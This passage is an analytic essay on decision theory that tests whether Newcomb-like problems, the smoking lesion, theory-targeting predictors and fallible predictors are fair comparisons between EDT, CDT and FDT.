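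The result of the policy test depends on what counts as a policy. Suppose two agents each go to Aleppo half the time. One uses the merchant's coin, and the other uses a mental trick whose result seems random to her but which Death can foresee. The first survives half the time and the second always dies. If a policy specified only the probability of going to each city, the two agents would have the same policy but different chances of survival, and the problem would fail the test.

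Levinstein and Soares treat using the merchant's coin as a separate action, alongside staying and fleeing, and assume that Death can foresee the result of any other randomising. Together these steps make the payoffs depend only on the agent's policy, and both are necessary. If using the coin is an action, the two agents have different policies, so Death may treat them differently. If Death can foresee every mental trick, he can't give one undecided agent a better chance than another with the same odds.

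If Death punishes people for randomising, the best policy changes, but the problem can still be fair. Suppose he kills anyone he expects to use the merchant's coin, whichever city she goes to. Using the coin is now worth −$1, so staying or fleeing is better and the problem is hopeless again. The problem still passes the policy test, because using the coin is one of the listed actions and Death treats everyone who uses it the same way.

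The verdict does change if Death objects to a method of choosing that isn't on the list. Suppose there is no merchant, and Death kills anyone who tosses their own coin but can only guess where to find people who choose on a whim. Two travellers with the same odds of being in each city could then have different chances of survival, so the problem fails the policy test, as Nozick's coin-flip clause can.

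## The smoking lesion

The smoking lesion problem has no predictor. The agent's choice correlates with her outcome because the same medical condition influences both. Yudkowsky and Soares credit the case to the philosopher Brian Skyrms, who published it in 1980. In their version, smoking does no harm, but some people have an arterial lesion that makes them love smoking and gives them a 99% chance of a fatal lung cancer. For people without the lesion, the chance is 1%. The agent can't observe whether she has the lesion or do anything about it. Smoking is worth $1,000 to her, even if she dies soon, and not dying of cancer is worth $1,000,000.

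| | Smoke | Refrain |
|---|---|---|
| Lesion | $11,000 | $10,000 |
| No lesion | $991,000 | $990,000 |

Smoking pays $1,000 more in either row and doesn't cause cancer, so a CDT agent smokes. An FDT agent also smokes, because her risk of cancer doesn't depend on the output of her decision function. An EDT agent, at least on a simple reading of the theory, refrains because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. If all smokers had it and nobody else did, she would value smoking at $11,000 and refraining at $990,000, the same figures as in Newcomb's problem. The lesion costs $980,000 on average, so EDT would recommend refraining even with a much weaker correlation, as long as the probability of having the lesion is more than 1/980 higher for smokers than for refrainers.

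Most people find this advice absurd. Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, uses a gene in place of the lesion and points out that the same reasoning would make an EDT agent give up coffee if a gene made people both enjoy coffee and develop cancer. The agent would lose the coffee without changing whether she has the gene.

Yet if smokers nearly always have the lesion and refrainers nearly always don't, refrainers are about $979,000 better off on average, and they could use the "Why aren't you rich?" argument against smokers. Yudkowsky and Soares nevertheless present the problem as one where CDT does better than EDT. Which comparison is right depends on how the lesion is distributed among agents, and the usual story doesn't specify this.

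### A chance event or a fixed trait

Suppose first that the lesion strikes at random, with the same probability p for every agent, whatever her policy. Then

- V(smoke) = $991,000 − p × $980,000
- V(refrain) = $990,000 − p × $980,000

The agent gains $1,000 by smoking, whatever p is. The mechanism uses only one fact about her, whether she has smoked, so the problem is action-determined, like Wells's coin toss for a cheque or an invoice. But on this reading the lesion is no more common among smokers than among refrainers. Smoking is therefore no longer evidence of the lesion, and an EDT agent who knows how the lesion is distributed also smokes.

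Suppose instead that people are born with or without the lesion and that it shapes what they choose. This restores the correlation, but the problem fails the swap check. If we remove the lesion from a smoker who has it and keep her policy the same, her expected payoff rises from $11,000 to $991,000, so there is no single value V(smoke). The problem about vaccines and genotypes fails for the same reason. Each person still gains $1,000 by smoking, so the advice to smoke may be good. But the difference in wealth between smokers and refrainers comes almost entirely from who had the lesion, so we can't use it to judge who chose well.

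If the lesion completely determined who smoked, there would be no healthy smokers in the record, and all smokers would appear to face the same odds. The problem would still be unfair, because the lesion would remain part of the mechanism that determines payoffs. The agent might not even have a proper choice. A commenter on the forum post *The Smoking Lesion doesn't really distinguish EDT from CDT* argues that if the lesion affects the agent's ability to reason, the question is ill defined, since she may be unable to carry out some of the available strategies.

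Both readings appear in the literature. Yudkowsky treats the common cause as a trait in his 2010 paper, where he replaces smoking with chewing gum because everyone knows that real smoking causes cancer. In his story, a study finds that 90% of people who chew gum die of throat abscesses before they are 50, compared with 10% of people who don't. A second study finds that most gum-chewers have a gene called CGTA, and reports these death rates:

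| | Chew gum | Don't chew gum |
|---|---|---|
| CGTA present | 89% | 99% |
| CGTA absent | 8% | 11% |

(The first study's figures must be rounded, since a weighted average of 89% and 8% can't be 90%.) Gum protects people with and without the gene. Chewers die more often only because the gene makes people both prone to abscesses and inclined to chew. Decision theorists call this kind of case Solomon's Problem, after Gibbard and Harper's example in which King Solomon wants to send for another man's wife. He knows that kings who do this are often overthrown, but only because they tend to lack charisma.

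Yudkowsky says that people who avoid gum do better because the background of the problem gives them an advantage. He denies that all agents who make the same choice do equally well, so Solomon's Problem is not decision-determined. It would be if a lottery assigned the gene to half of all people regardless of their policies. Chewers would then do better, with 48.5% dying compared with 55% of abstainers.

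### A random cause that influences the choice

The correlation can also hold when the cause is assigned at random, as long as it then influences the agent. Yudkowsky gives the example of Newcomb's Soda. Each participant in a trial drinks one of two sodas, assigned at random with equal odds. One creates a subconscious desire for chocolate ice cream and the other a subconscious desire for vanilla. Participants can't detect the desire by introspection. They then choose one of the two flavours. Everyone who drank the soda that creates a desire for chocolate receives $1,000,000 after the study, and everyone who eats vanilla ice cream receives $1,000. In the past, 90% of those who chose each flavour had drunk the matching soda.

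Because the odds of each soda are the same for everyone, the policies have definite values:

- V(always eat vanilla) = $501,000
- V(always eat chocolate) = $500,000
- V(follow the hidden desire) = $500,500

Someone who tosses a fair coin to choose a flavour also averages $500,500, because the average depends only on how often the agent eats vanilla. But her possible payoffs differ from those of the person who follows the desire, because she might get both prizes or neither. The problem therefore passes the strict policy test only if we count the hidden desire as something a policy can respond to.

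An EDT agent who applies the 90% figure to herself values chocolate at $900,000 and vanilla at $101,000, so she eats chocolate and loses $1,000. This looks like a better case against EDT than an inborn lesion because nobody starts with an advantage, but it works only if she accepts that the figure applies to her. If EDT agents' reasoning leads them to chocolate whichever soda they drank, half of them will have drunk each soda, and eating chocolate will not be evidence of a million dollars. An EDT agent who knows this about herself should eat vanilla.

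### The tickle defence

Ellery Eells developed the tickle defence of EDT for problems like the smoking lesion. If the lesion makes people smoke by making them want to, an agent who has noticed the desire learns nothing more about the lesion by acting on it. The defence doesn't help EDT against XOR blackmail.

Suppose that 90% of people who feel the desire have the lesion, whether or not they go on to smoke. An agent who notices that she has the desire values smoking at $109,000 and refraining at $108,000. Both figures are low because she has learned that she probably has the lesion. But the probability that she has it is 90% whether or not she smokes, so EDT recommends smoking. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a gene that makes people like grapes and spontaneously combust. Someone who finds that she wants grapes may as well eat them, because eating them gives her no further evidence about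 whether she has the gene.

The defence is harder to apply when the agent can't identify her own motives. Eells answered that a tentative decision is itself evidence. An agent who notices that she is leaning towards smoking can update on that, reconsider, and repeat until her decision stops changing. Yudkowsky objects that it might never stop. He also notes that, although the simple defence seems to let an EDT agent chew gum and still take one box in Newcomb's problem, Eells concluded that his more elaborate version leads her to take both boxes. An EDT agent could avoid this by using the defence only for gum, but she would need a reason to treat the two problems differently.

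Whether EDT loses depends partly on what the agent knows about herself. Another commenter on the forum post points out that she can check whether she enjoys smoking only in some versions of the problem. If she can check, EDT and CDT give the same advice, so neither does better.

### Is it a fair case against EDT?

Yudkowsky and Soares use the problem to defend FDT. When a causal decision theorist complains that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality, they reply that EDT's irrationality is already clear from how badly it does in the smoking lesion problem, and that no such independent evidence counts against FDT. They also count outperforming EDT in this problem as one of FDT's advantages.

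This is hard to reconcile with their informal standard of fairness. If the lesion is a trait, the outcome depends on more than the agent's behaviour. If it is a chance event unrelated to the agent's policy, an EDT agent refrains from smoking only if she wrongly believes that smoking is evidence of the lesion. So neither version is a fair problem in which EDT loses.

Yudkowsky and Soares come close to conceding this. To block the tickle defence, they suppose that the agent's preferences depend on whether she has the lesion, and that she can't tell which preferences she has. Smoking is worth $1,000 to her if she has the lesion and −$1 if she doesn't, so the $991,000 for healthy smokers applies only in their simpler version of the problem. An FDT agent with the lesion calculates that smoking gains her p × $1,000, where p is her probability of having the lesion. She counts the $1,000 only in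 the case where she has the lesion, because if she were healthy, a decision function with the other preferences would determine what she did.

Yudkowsky and Soares agree with Eells that the smoking lesion problem is contrived, and think it is even more unfair to EDT than people generally suppose. In a population of EDT agents, nobody would smoke, so smoking and the lesion would not be correlated. For the agent's beliefs to be accurate, she would have to live among people who decide differently from her and be unaware that they do. They call the problem "badly confused", say that EDT can "rightfully claim abuse", and recommend that philosophers abandon it.

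The smoking lesion isn't independent evidence that EDT is irrational, at least by their own standard of fairness. This doesn't defeat their wider case against EDT, which rests on XOR blackmail, a problem that is fair by that standard.

*Smoking Lesion Steelman* also calls the problem ill-posed, and tries to repair it by explicitly assuming that agents have no access to their own source code and don't know their own utility functions. Applying the policy test to such a version still requires specifying whether agents with the same policy have the same chance of the harmful condition.

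### What a CDT agent would pay to be bound

Despite its faults, the case raises a question that Nozick put to one-boxers in 1969. If it is right to smoke or chew gum because the choice can't affect the underlying condition, why isn't it right to take both boxes because the choice can't affect what is in them? Gibbard and Harper said the two problems have the same structure, and argued that a rational agent can't consistently take one box and smoke.

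Yudkowsky answers by asking what a CDT agent would do if she could bind herself in advance. She would pay up to $979,000 to commit to one-boxing before a 99% accurate predictor made his forecast. But committing not to smoke, before any cancer spreads, would cost her the $1,000 she gets from smoking and leave her risk of cancer unchanged, so she would pay almost $1,000 to avoid that commitment.

A CDT agent planning ahead would therefore choose to take one box and to smoke, the combination that Gibbard and Harper considered inconsistent. Her reasons would be purely causal, so the two problems must differ in their causal structure. Her policy affects what the predictor does in Newcomb's problem, but in the smoking lesion problem it affects only whether she gets the pleasure of smoking.

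An EDT agent's plans also change with time. Before she drinks Newcomb's soda, committing to vanilla ice cream gives her no evidence about which soda she will get, so she values that commitment $1,000 more than committing to chocolate. When she later chooses an ice cream, she prefers chocolate, unless she has realised that the 90% figure doesn't apply to her.

Yudkowsky tried both problems on four friends who had not heard of Newcomb's problem. Three took one box, and all four eventually chose vanilla, though one had first said chocolate. The sample is very small, but the answers count against Nozick's later suggestion that people weigh causal and evidential value together. The payoffs and probabilities are the same in both problems, so anyone who gave evidential value enough weight to take one box should also have chosen chocolate.

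None of this shows that a CDT agent should take one box if she failed to bind herself in time. She can argue that once the forecast is made, the contents of the box are as far beyond her control as a lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the predictor's model of her still matches her decision, whereas a lesion contains no model. Their reply assumes that the predictor models her decision. Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, quotes a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor may simply know of a gene that determines the choice. A commitment would not change that gene.

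## Predictors that reward or punish a named decision theory

In the smoking lesion problem, some people do worse because of a condition that nobody chose to give them. A predictor can create the same sort of inequality on purpose by paying followers of one decision theory more than followers of another. The most blatant cases fail the policy test, but a problem whose rules mention a theory still passes if it pays the same amount to everyone who takes the same action.

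### Paying for the theory itself

Yudkowsky describes a case he calls the Alphabetical Box. A superintelligent being offers a parent two boxes, A containing $1,000 and B containing $2,000. It will kill her daughter unless she decides by picking whichever option comes first in the alphabet. Taking box A isn't enough if she does so because she has worked out that it will save her daughter. She would then be choosing by weighing consequences, and the being would know, because it can read her thoughts. Yudkowsky thinks a human might have no way to pass the test. An agent that could rewrite its own program might add an exception that makes it alphabetise, without calculating anything, during the hour of the test.

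In a gentler version, box A is opaque and box B still holds $2,000. A predictor who never errs has put $1,000,000 in box A only if he expects the agent to choose alphabetically. An alphabetiser takes box A and gets the million. If we replace her algorithm with one that weighs consequences but still takes box A, she gets nothing. Her policy is the same in both cases, so V(take box A) has no single value and the problem fails the test.

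The payoff would still depend on more than the agent's policy if we added "rewrite your own program" to the list of actions. An agent that has always chosen alphabetically and one that weighs consequences could both leave their programs alone and take box A, but only the alphabetical chooser would find the million.

Yudkowsky argues against CDT because a CDT agent who expects to face Newcomb's problem would want to replace her algorithm. An agent who maximises expected value would also want to replace hers if she expected to face the Alphabetical Box, but Yudkowsky doesn't count that against maximising expected value, because the problem favours a particular algorithm. So wanting to replace an algorithm counts against it only if the problem is fair.

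His other example is a predictor who hates the followers of a theory called Q, which recommends one-boxing in Newcomb's problem. At 7 a.m. the predictor inspects a woman named Quenya. If she follows Q, he leaves box B empty, and otherwise he puts $1,000,000 in it. He ignores what she would choose, so nobody has a reason to leave box A behind, and everyone takes both boxes. Quenya gets $1,000, while a CDT agent who does the same gets $1,001,000. Quenya could not have got the million by choosing differently, whereas a CDT agent in Newcomb's problem could have got it by being someone who takes one box.

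People can also punish a theory's supporters without predicting anything. In *functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong*, a critic of FDT imagines a government that tortures everyone who thinks FDT is right. The critic adds that FDT's supporters are already worse off in the actual world because academic philosophers will think them silly. The imagined government punishes a belief rather than a policy, so it would torture someone who is convinced by FDT but always acts on CDT, but not someone who acts as FDT recommends without having heard of it.

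*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander 2026) offers a notation that makes this kind of unfairness easy to see. Each quantity in a model is a function of other quantities, and a variable D stands for the agent's decision theory. In an ordinary problem, D affects the agent's payoff only through what she does. To model the predictor who hates Q, we would have to put D directly into the function that determines what is in box B.

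### Paying for behaviour in another problem

Yudkowsky and Soares's mind reader, who gives $1,000,000 to anyone who would two-box in Newcomb's problem, is harder to classify. The agent who meets him has nothing to decide. If her policy covers only this meeting, the payoffs don't depend only on policy, because everyone has the same empty policy but some people receive $1,000,000 and others receive nothing. Yudkowsky and Soares also mention a game that punishes people for taking $100 in a separate problem. CDT agents do badly in this game because they would take the $100, but Yudkowsky and Soares don't regard that as evidence against CDT.

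If a policy covers every problem the agent might face, it includes her answer to Newcomb's problem, and the mind reader passes. We then have to evaluate her policy over both problems together. Suppose that she will certainly face Newcomb's problem, with a predictor who is right 99% of the time, and that she will also meet the mind reader with probability q. If the mind reader never errs, then

- V(one-box) = $990,000
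- V(two-box) = $11,000 + q × $1,000,000

Two-boxing is the better policy if q is above 97.9%. The combined problem isn't obviously unfair, as long as the agent knows about both parts. An employer does something similar by taking candidates to lunch and hiring the ones who are polite to the waiter.

But with policies this broad, the test would exclude only rewards for differences that never affect what anyone would do in any situation. Someone who follows Q and someone who follows CDT would act differently in some situation, so their broad policies differ, and the predictor who hates Q could pay them different amounts and still pass the test. The employer who gives Ann a bonus for her arithmetic could also pass, because her broad policy differs from Bo's. They make the same choices on their own commute, but in a town with slower trains her estimates would sometimes favour the bus while he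 went on following his father's rule.

This is a good reason to limit policies to the dilemma at hand, as Yudkowsky and Soares do in their definition of fairness. We then have to decide where one dilemma stops and the next begins, as with the predictor who looks up an agent's choices in earlier rounds.

### Naming a theory but paying for the action

*A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses* (Skalse, 2021) describes a problem whose rules mention a decision theory but don't reward anyone for following it. Let XDT be any decision theory that always permits at least one option. In the problem DP(XDT), the agent may take one of two boxes but not both. The transparent box holds $1,000. The opaque box is empty if XDT permits taking it, and otherwise holds $2,000. The agent knows all this.

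| What XDT permits | Opaque box holds | A follower of XDT gets | Best sum available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the transparent box | $2,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Only the opaque box | $0 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Either box | $0 | $1,000 or $0 | $1,000 |

If XDT permits only one of the boxes, an agent who takes the other box gets $1,000 more than XDT's followers. If XDT permits either box, a follower can do as well as anyone by taking the transparent box, but XDT equally permits her to take the empty one.

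DP(XDT) nevertheless passes the policy test. Once we specify XDT, its recommendation is fixed, and so is the sum in the opaque box. V(take the transparent box) is $1,000 and V(take the opaque box) is either $2,000 or $0, and both values are the same for every player. Skalse points out that someone could set up the boxes without knowing which theory the player follows. In Sjölander's notation, XDT is a constant in the mechanism, and the variable D doesn't appear in the rule for filling the box.

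The usual excuses for losing don't work in DP(XDT) either. XDT's followers can't reply, as Joyce's Rachel does, that the winners had better options, because the boxes hold the same sums for everyone. DP(XDT) therefore passes even the equal-options test, which Newcomb's problem fails. It doesn't require an implausibly good predictor, because setting it up requires only working out what XDT recommends, which XDT's followers must be able to do anyway. The loser also differs from someone who sensibly declines a lottery ticket that happens to win, because she knows the rule for filling the box, and that rule and XDT together entail what is in it.

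In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares describe a game with the same structure. It punishes anyone who takes the same action as a copy of Fiona, their FDT agent. Suppose, for example, that the copy has pressed one of two buttons, and anyone who presses the other one gets $100. If the copy pressed the left button, V(left) is $0 and V(right) is $100 for every player. Fiona runs the same decision function on the same information as her copy, so she also presses the left button and gets nothing. Carl, their CDT agent, gets the $100 if he can work out or guess which button the copy pressed.

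Two more elaborate cases target timeless decision theory (TDT), the forerunner of FDT that Yudkowsky presented in 2010. In one, a predictor has simulated a TDT agent facing this same problem. Box A holds $1,000, and the predictor has put $1,000,000 in box B if and only if the simulated agent took box B alone. A real TDT agent treats her own choice and the simulated one as results of the same calculation, so she takes only box B, as she would in Newcomb's problem. The simulated agent did the same, so box B is full. Anyone who follows a different theory can work this out and take both boxes.

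- V(one-box) = $1,000,000
- V(two-box) = $1,001,000

A CDT agent who took one box on a whim would get the same $1,000,000 as the TDT agent, so the problem passes the swap check. The TDT agent loses $1,000 because she regards the simulation as a simulation of her, and the predictor never checks which theory she follows. If some trivial quirk convinced her otherwise, she would take both boxes and collect the extra $1,000, whatever the predictor thought of the quirk. If box A held just under $1,000,000, everyone else could leave with almost twice as much as she does.

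In the other case there are ten numbered boxes, and the agent may take only one. The predictor has run many simulations of a TDT agent on this problem and put $1,000,000 in the box she was least likely to take. If several boxes tied, he used the one with the lowest number. A TDT agent does best by picking each box with 10% probability. All ten boxes then tie, so the money is in box 1, and she wins an average of $100,000. Other agents can work this out and take box 1. This problem passes too, because a CDT agent who picked at random would also average $100,000.

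The rule about ties is essential to the ten-box problem, because everyone except the TDT agent can use it to find the money. A participant in the discussion *sneaky strategies for tdt* considers a simpler game, in which the predictor simulates whoever is playing and puts the money where she won't choose. The obvious response is to randomise. That doesn't guarantee a win, but no other player can do better.

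Procreation is a less mechanical example whose fairness is disputed. A man knows that having children would make him miserable. He also has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT, so if FDT advised against having children, he would probably not exist. He values existing, even miserably, so FDT tells him to have children. Heighn, a defender of FDT, objects that the case punishes people for following FDT and not for what they decide. *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory* answers that these people could do better by following CDT and staying childless.

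Heighn's objection fails under the policy test. The father's theory is a fixed fact about the past, and any man in this position is happier without children, whichever theory he follows. A man who usually followed FDT but stayed childless would lose nothing. Heighn is right, though, that the comparison is odd, because both men have a father who followed FDT, but only one man's relation to his father's theory affects his reasoning.

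### Comparing each theory on its own version

Yudkowsky and Soares suggest a similar fix for the copying game, in which both Fiona and Carl have to act differently from Fiona. They would compare Fiona's result in that game with Carl's result when he has to act differently from a copy of Carl, rather than with his result when he has to act differently from Fiona.

The table applies the same idea to three of the problems, using TDT and CDT. The middle column shows the result that makes TDT look bad, and the last column shows the result the repair would give instead.

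| Problem | TDT agent, version naming TDT | CDT agent, version naming TDT | CDT agent, version naming CDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box B is empty for followers of the named theory | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |
| $100 for acting differently from a copy | $0 | Up to $100 | $0 |
| Box B depends on a simulated agent's choice | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The theories now tie in the first two problems, and the result is reversed in the third. A simulated CDT agent would take both boxes, so box B is empty in the version that names CDT, and the real CDT agent gets $1,000. The verdict on Procreation also changes. If a CDT agent's father had followed CDT, he would have stayed childless, and the agent would probably never have been born, which the man in the story considers worse than a miserable life.

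The repair doesn't affect Newcomb's problem, because that problem's mechanism doesn't refer to any decision theory. It also gives a reasonable verdict on DP(XDT). Followers of a theory that permits only the transparent box get $1,000 in that theory's version of the problem, while followers of one that permits only the opaque box get nothing. No theory can get its followers the $2,000. Skalse thinks one could therefore reasonably say that XDT ought to recommend the transparent box. But followers of a rival theory, facing the same two boxes, would presumably not be wrong to take the opaque one. What it is rational to do would then depend on which theory the agent already follows. Skalse doesn't develop this position, and suspects that it amounts to saying that the two agents face different problems.

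Yudkowsky and Soares admit that a problem unfair to one theory may not always have a matching version for another. The ten-box problem shows how this can happen. In the version that names CDT, the predictor needs to know how likely a simulated CDT agent is to take each box. Whichever box the agent expects to take, she has reason to think the money is in another box, so she may waver as she does in Death in Damascus and never settle on any probabilities.

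The repair also depends on how we describe the problem. When the copy of Fiona has pressed the left button, the payoffs are the same as in a plain offer of $100 for pressing the right one. The plain offer names nobody, so there is no theory to replace, and Fiona would press the right button and collect the $100. To treat the two games differently, we have to consider something besides V, such as what the player knows about where the payoffs came from.

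### Requiring the same beliefs

One of Skalse's own responses to DP(XDT) does consider what the player knows. It requires a more exact account of when two agents face the same problem, and Skalse distinguishes three ways in which their situations can match:

- **Physical equivalence:** the situations have the same possible states and actions, and each action has the same consequences, with the same value to the agent.
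- **Experiential equivalence:** the agents observe the same things before they choose.
- **Epistemic equivalence:** the agents assign the same probability to every proposition when they choose.

In DP(XDT), a follower of XDT and a follower of a rival theory are in physically and experientially equivalent situations. But if they know which theories they follow, they can infer different things from their own choices. If the follower of XDT takes the opaque box, she can conclude that XDT permits taking it and that it is therefore empty. The follower of the rival theory can't conclude this from taking the box. If facing the same problem requires epistemic equivalence, the two agents face different problems, and the difference in their winnings doesn't show that either theory is better.

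The requirement also handles the problem with the simulated TDT agent, where a CDT agent can be sure that she is not the simulation but a TDT agent may not be able to tell. The requirement separates the copying game from the plain offer of $100 as well, since Fiona can infer which button pays from her own choice in the copying game but not in the plain offer.

Requiring the agents to be in the same epistemic state excludes too much, though. Skalse notes that it would disqualify some versions of Newcomb's problem. An EDT agent and a CDT agent who know their own theories can predict their own choices and so infer what is in box B. The EDT agent expects it to be full and the CDT agent expects it to be empty, so their epistemic states differ. If they couldn't predict their own choices, they might be in the same state. Whether Newcomb's problem was a fair comparison would then depend on how well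 the agents knew themselves.

Taken literally, the requirement would exclude even Yudkowsky's plain offer of $10 for X and nothing for Y. "I will take X" is a proposition too, and an agent who expects to take X assigns it a different probability from one who expects to take Y. We could avoid this by counting only beliefs about the payoffs, including beliefs about what the agent's choice would reveal about them. The plain offer would then meet the requirement, but Newcomb's problem still wouldn't for agents who know themselves well.

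### Banning copies of the agent

A third possible repair is to ban mechanisms that contain a copy of the agent. This excludes the copying game for Fiona and both problems with simulated TDT agents. But Newcomb's predictor may also work by simulating the agent, and a complete ban would exclude Newcomb's problem in those cases.

It would also exclude the prisoner's dilemma against a twin. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, an agent and her psychological twin each get $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. FDT agents cooperate with their twins and CDT agents defect against theirs, so each FDT agent ends up $999,000 richer than each CDT agent.

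A narrower ban would allow the mechanism to model whoever is playing, but not to contain an agent who stays the same when the player changes. It would allow Newcomb's predictor, because he models Carl when Carl is choosing and Fiona when Fiona is. It would rule out the game with the copy of Fiona, because the game contains her copy even when Carl is playing. It would allow the prisoner's dilemma if each player meets her own twin, but not if everyone plays against Fiona's twin, who believes that she is playing against Fiona. That twin cooperates, so Carl can defect and get $1,001,000 while Fiona cooperates and gets $1,000,000, the same sums as in the problem with the simulated TDT agent.

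Of the three repairs, this one does best at keeping Newcomb's problem while excluding the games that resemble it, but it has two serious gaps. First, DP(XDT) contains no copy of anyone, only the result of a calculation about what XDT permits, so the ban doesn't cover it. If we extend the ban to such calculations, whoever sets up the boxes can write down the result, throw the calculation away, and put the same sums in the boxes. Second, the ban excludes some ordinary situations. If Fiona plays cards with another FDT agent, the game contains a fixed agent who reasons as she does, and it would still contain that agent if Carl took her seat. Few people would call the card game unfair for that reason.

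A critic can also design a problem to exploit a theory that the problem's mechanism never mentions. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, describe a case in which CDT's followers make a choice that loses money on average, although they could walk away at no loss. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. The day before, she put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy, and her predictions are right 75% of the time. The buyer cannot randomise in a way that she can't predict.

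She can have predicted the purchase of at most one box, so a CDT buyer must think that at least one of them is at least 50% likely to contain the money. By his causal calculation, that box is worth $1.50 or more, and he pays $1 for it. But whichever box he buys has only a 25% chance of containing the money:

- V(buy either box) = 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25
- V(buy nothing) = $0

An EDT agent buys nothing. The offer passes the policy test and also satisfies the narrower ban on copies, because the seller predicts the choice of whoever gets the offer. If her predictions are equally accurate for everyone, an EDT agent who bought a box on impulse would lose the same 25 cents on average.

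## Predictors that make mistakes

Soares and Fallenstein call it a common misconception that Newcomb-like problems require a perfect predictor. The seller of the two boxes, for example, is wrong about a quarter of her customers and still makes money from CDT's followers. Fairness doesn't require a perfect predictor either. A problem can pass the policy test even if the predictor is often wrong, as long as the error rate is the same for all agents who share a policy.

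### Errors that fall equally on everyone

A predictor's error is uniform if mistakes are equally likely for all agents with the same policy. Two one-boxers then have the same distribution of payoffs whatever their algorithms, because the error acts like a coin toss with the same odds for both. A problem that passes the policy test with a perfect predictor therefore still passes with uniform errors. But the errors change each policy's expected payoff, and with enough of them a different policy becomes the best one.

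In opaque Newcomb, let R be the predictor's accuracy about one-boxers and two-boxers alike. One-boxing is the better policy if

R × $1,000,000 > $1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,000,000,

which simplifies to R > 0.5005. At an accuracy of exactly 50.05%, both policies average $500,500. The threshold is this low because the million is so large compared with the $1,000. A one-boxer gives up $1,000, and her chance of finding the box full is R instead of 1 − R. That is a good trade if the difference between the two chances is more than one in a thousand.

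The same reasoning applies to counterfactual mugging. Someone who pays gives up $100 on tails for a better chance of $10,000 on heads. Paying is worthwhile only if it raises that chance by more than one percentage point, so R must be above 50.5%. In the table, Parfit's driver and the termite predictor also have accuracy R, and the risk of termites is 1%.

| Problem | Better policy if R is high enough | Alternative | Accuracy needed |
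|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque Newcomb | One-box: R × $1,000,000 | Two-box: $1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,000,000 | Above 50.05% |
| Parfit's hitchhiker | Pay: −R × $1,000 − (1 − R) × $1,000,000 | Don't pay: −R × $1,000,000 | Above 50.025% |
| Counterfactual mugging | Pay: R × $5,000 − $50 | Refuse: (1 − R) × $5,000 | Above 50.5% |
| XOR blackmail | Refuse: −$10,000 | Pay: −$10,010 − R × $980 | Any |

In XOR blackmail, refusing is better at any accuracy because paying never benefits the owner. A fallible predictor writes to some payers who have termites and fails to write to some who don't, but every payer who gets a letter loses $1,000 by paying. Even if the predictor guesses at random, payers are $500 worse off on average than refusers. With a 1% risk of termites, an EDT agent who has opened the letter still pays whenever the predictor's accuracy is above about 51.3%.

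The thresholds depend on the stakes, so accuracy slightly better than chance is not always enough. Soares and Fallenstein consider a prisoner's dilemma in which the other player takes the same action as the agent 90% of the time. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets nothing. Cooperating yields 1.8 on average and defecting yields 1.2, but cooperating is the better policy only if the actions match more than 75% of the time. With the larger sums in Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the threshold is 50.05%, as in Newcomb's problem.

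Uniform error also allows a predictor to be more accurate about one policy than another, as in the noisy version of transparent Newcomb. Suppose a predictor fills the opaque box for 30% of one-boxers and 20% of two-boxers. The predictor is wrong about most one-boxers, but they average $300,000, while two-boxers average $201,000. The problem still counts as fair, and one-boxing is still the better policy.

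### Blackmail by mistake

Refusing to pay a blackmailer may be the better policy only if the predictor is much more accurate. In mechanical blackmail, Yudkowsky and Soares's case of the blackmailer's program, refusing is better only if the blackmailer mistakenly targets fewer than 0.1% of refusers.

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that their FDT agent refuses to pay at an error rate of 0.09%, even when she is holding the letter and knows that the blackmailer has misjudged her. They then say she would pay if the error rate were 0.011%. This must be a slip, because 0.011% is lower than 0.09%, and refusers would lose only $110 on average. The argument works with 0.11%, because refusers would then lose $1,100 on average and paying would be better.

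If the blackmailer also overlooks some payers, paying costs less on average, so the two policies tie at a lower error rate. For example, if she misses one payer in ten, payers lose $900 on average, and the policies tie when she mistakenly targets 0.09% of refusers. If she is equally accurate about payers and refusers, refusing is better only when that accuracy is above about 99.9%, because one mistake costs a refuser as much as a thousand payments. In Soares and Fallenstein's original version, the blackmailer demands $100 million and threatens $150 million of damage, so refusing is better if she mistakenly targets fewer than two-thirds of refusers.

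A sensible blackmailer may still send letters to people who would refuse to pay, even though publishing the secret costs her $1,000,000 too. She makes a profit only if more than about 99.9% of the people she targets pay. But if only one person in 10,000 would refuse, she can target everyone without predicting anything and still gain about $900 per letter on average. Every refuser then gets a letter, so paying is the better policy. The problem still passes the policy test, because the blackmailer treats everybody alike.

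### Agents who are harder to predict

Newcomb's problem becomes unfair if the predictor's accuracy depends on the agent's algorithm. For example, the predictor might be right 99% of the time about agents with simple algorithms but 50% of the time about agents with complex ones.

| | One-box | Two-box |
|---|---|---|
| Simple algorithm | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| Complex algorithm | $500,000 | $501,000 |

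Making a simple one-boxer's algorithm complex without changing her policy lowers her expected payoff by $490,000. V(one-box) therefore has no single value, and the problem fails the swap check. Unlike Nozick's coin-flip clause, the rule for filling the box doesn't mention how anyone decides. The payoff still depends on the algorithm because the predictor reads some agents more accurately than others, even if he is trying to treat everyone alike.

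These errors can badly distort a comparison between theories. Suppose the only FDT agents are complex, the only CDT agents are simple, and everyone knows how the predictor works. The prediction is no better than a coin toss for a complex agent, so the FDT agents take both boxes and average $501,000. The CDT agents also take both boxes and average $11,000. Both groups make the same choice, so the $490,000 difference is no evidence about which theory is better to follow.

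The predictor's overall record may not show that he is less accurate for people with complex algorithms. If 98% of people have simple algorithms, he is right about 98% of the time overall, and a complex one-boxer who trusts that figure will expect $980,000 when the correct expectation is $500,000.

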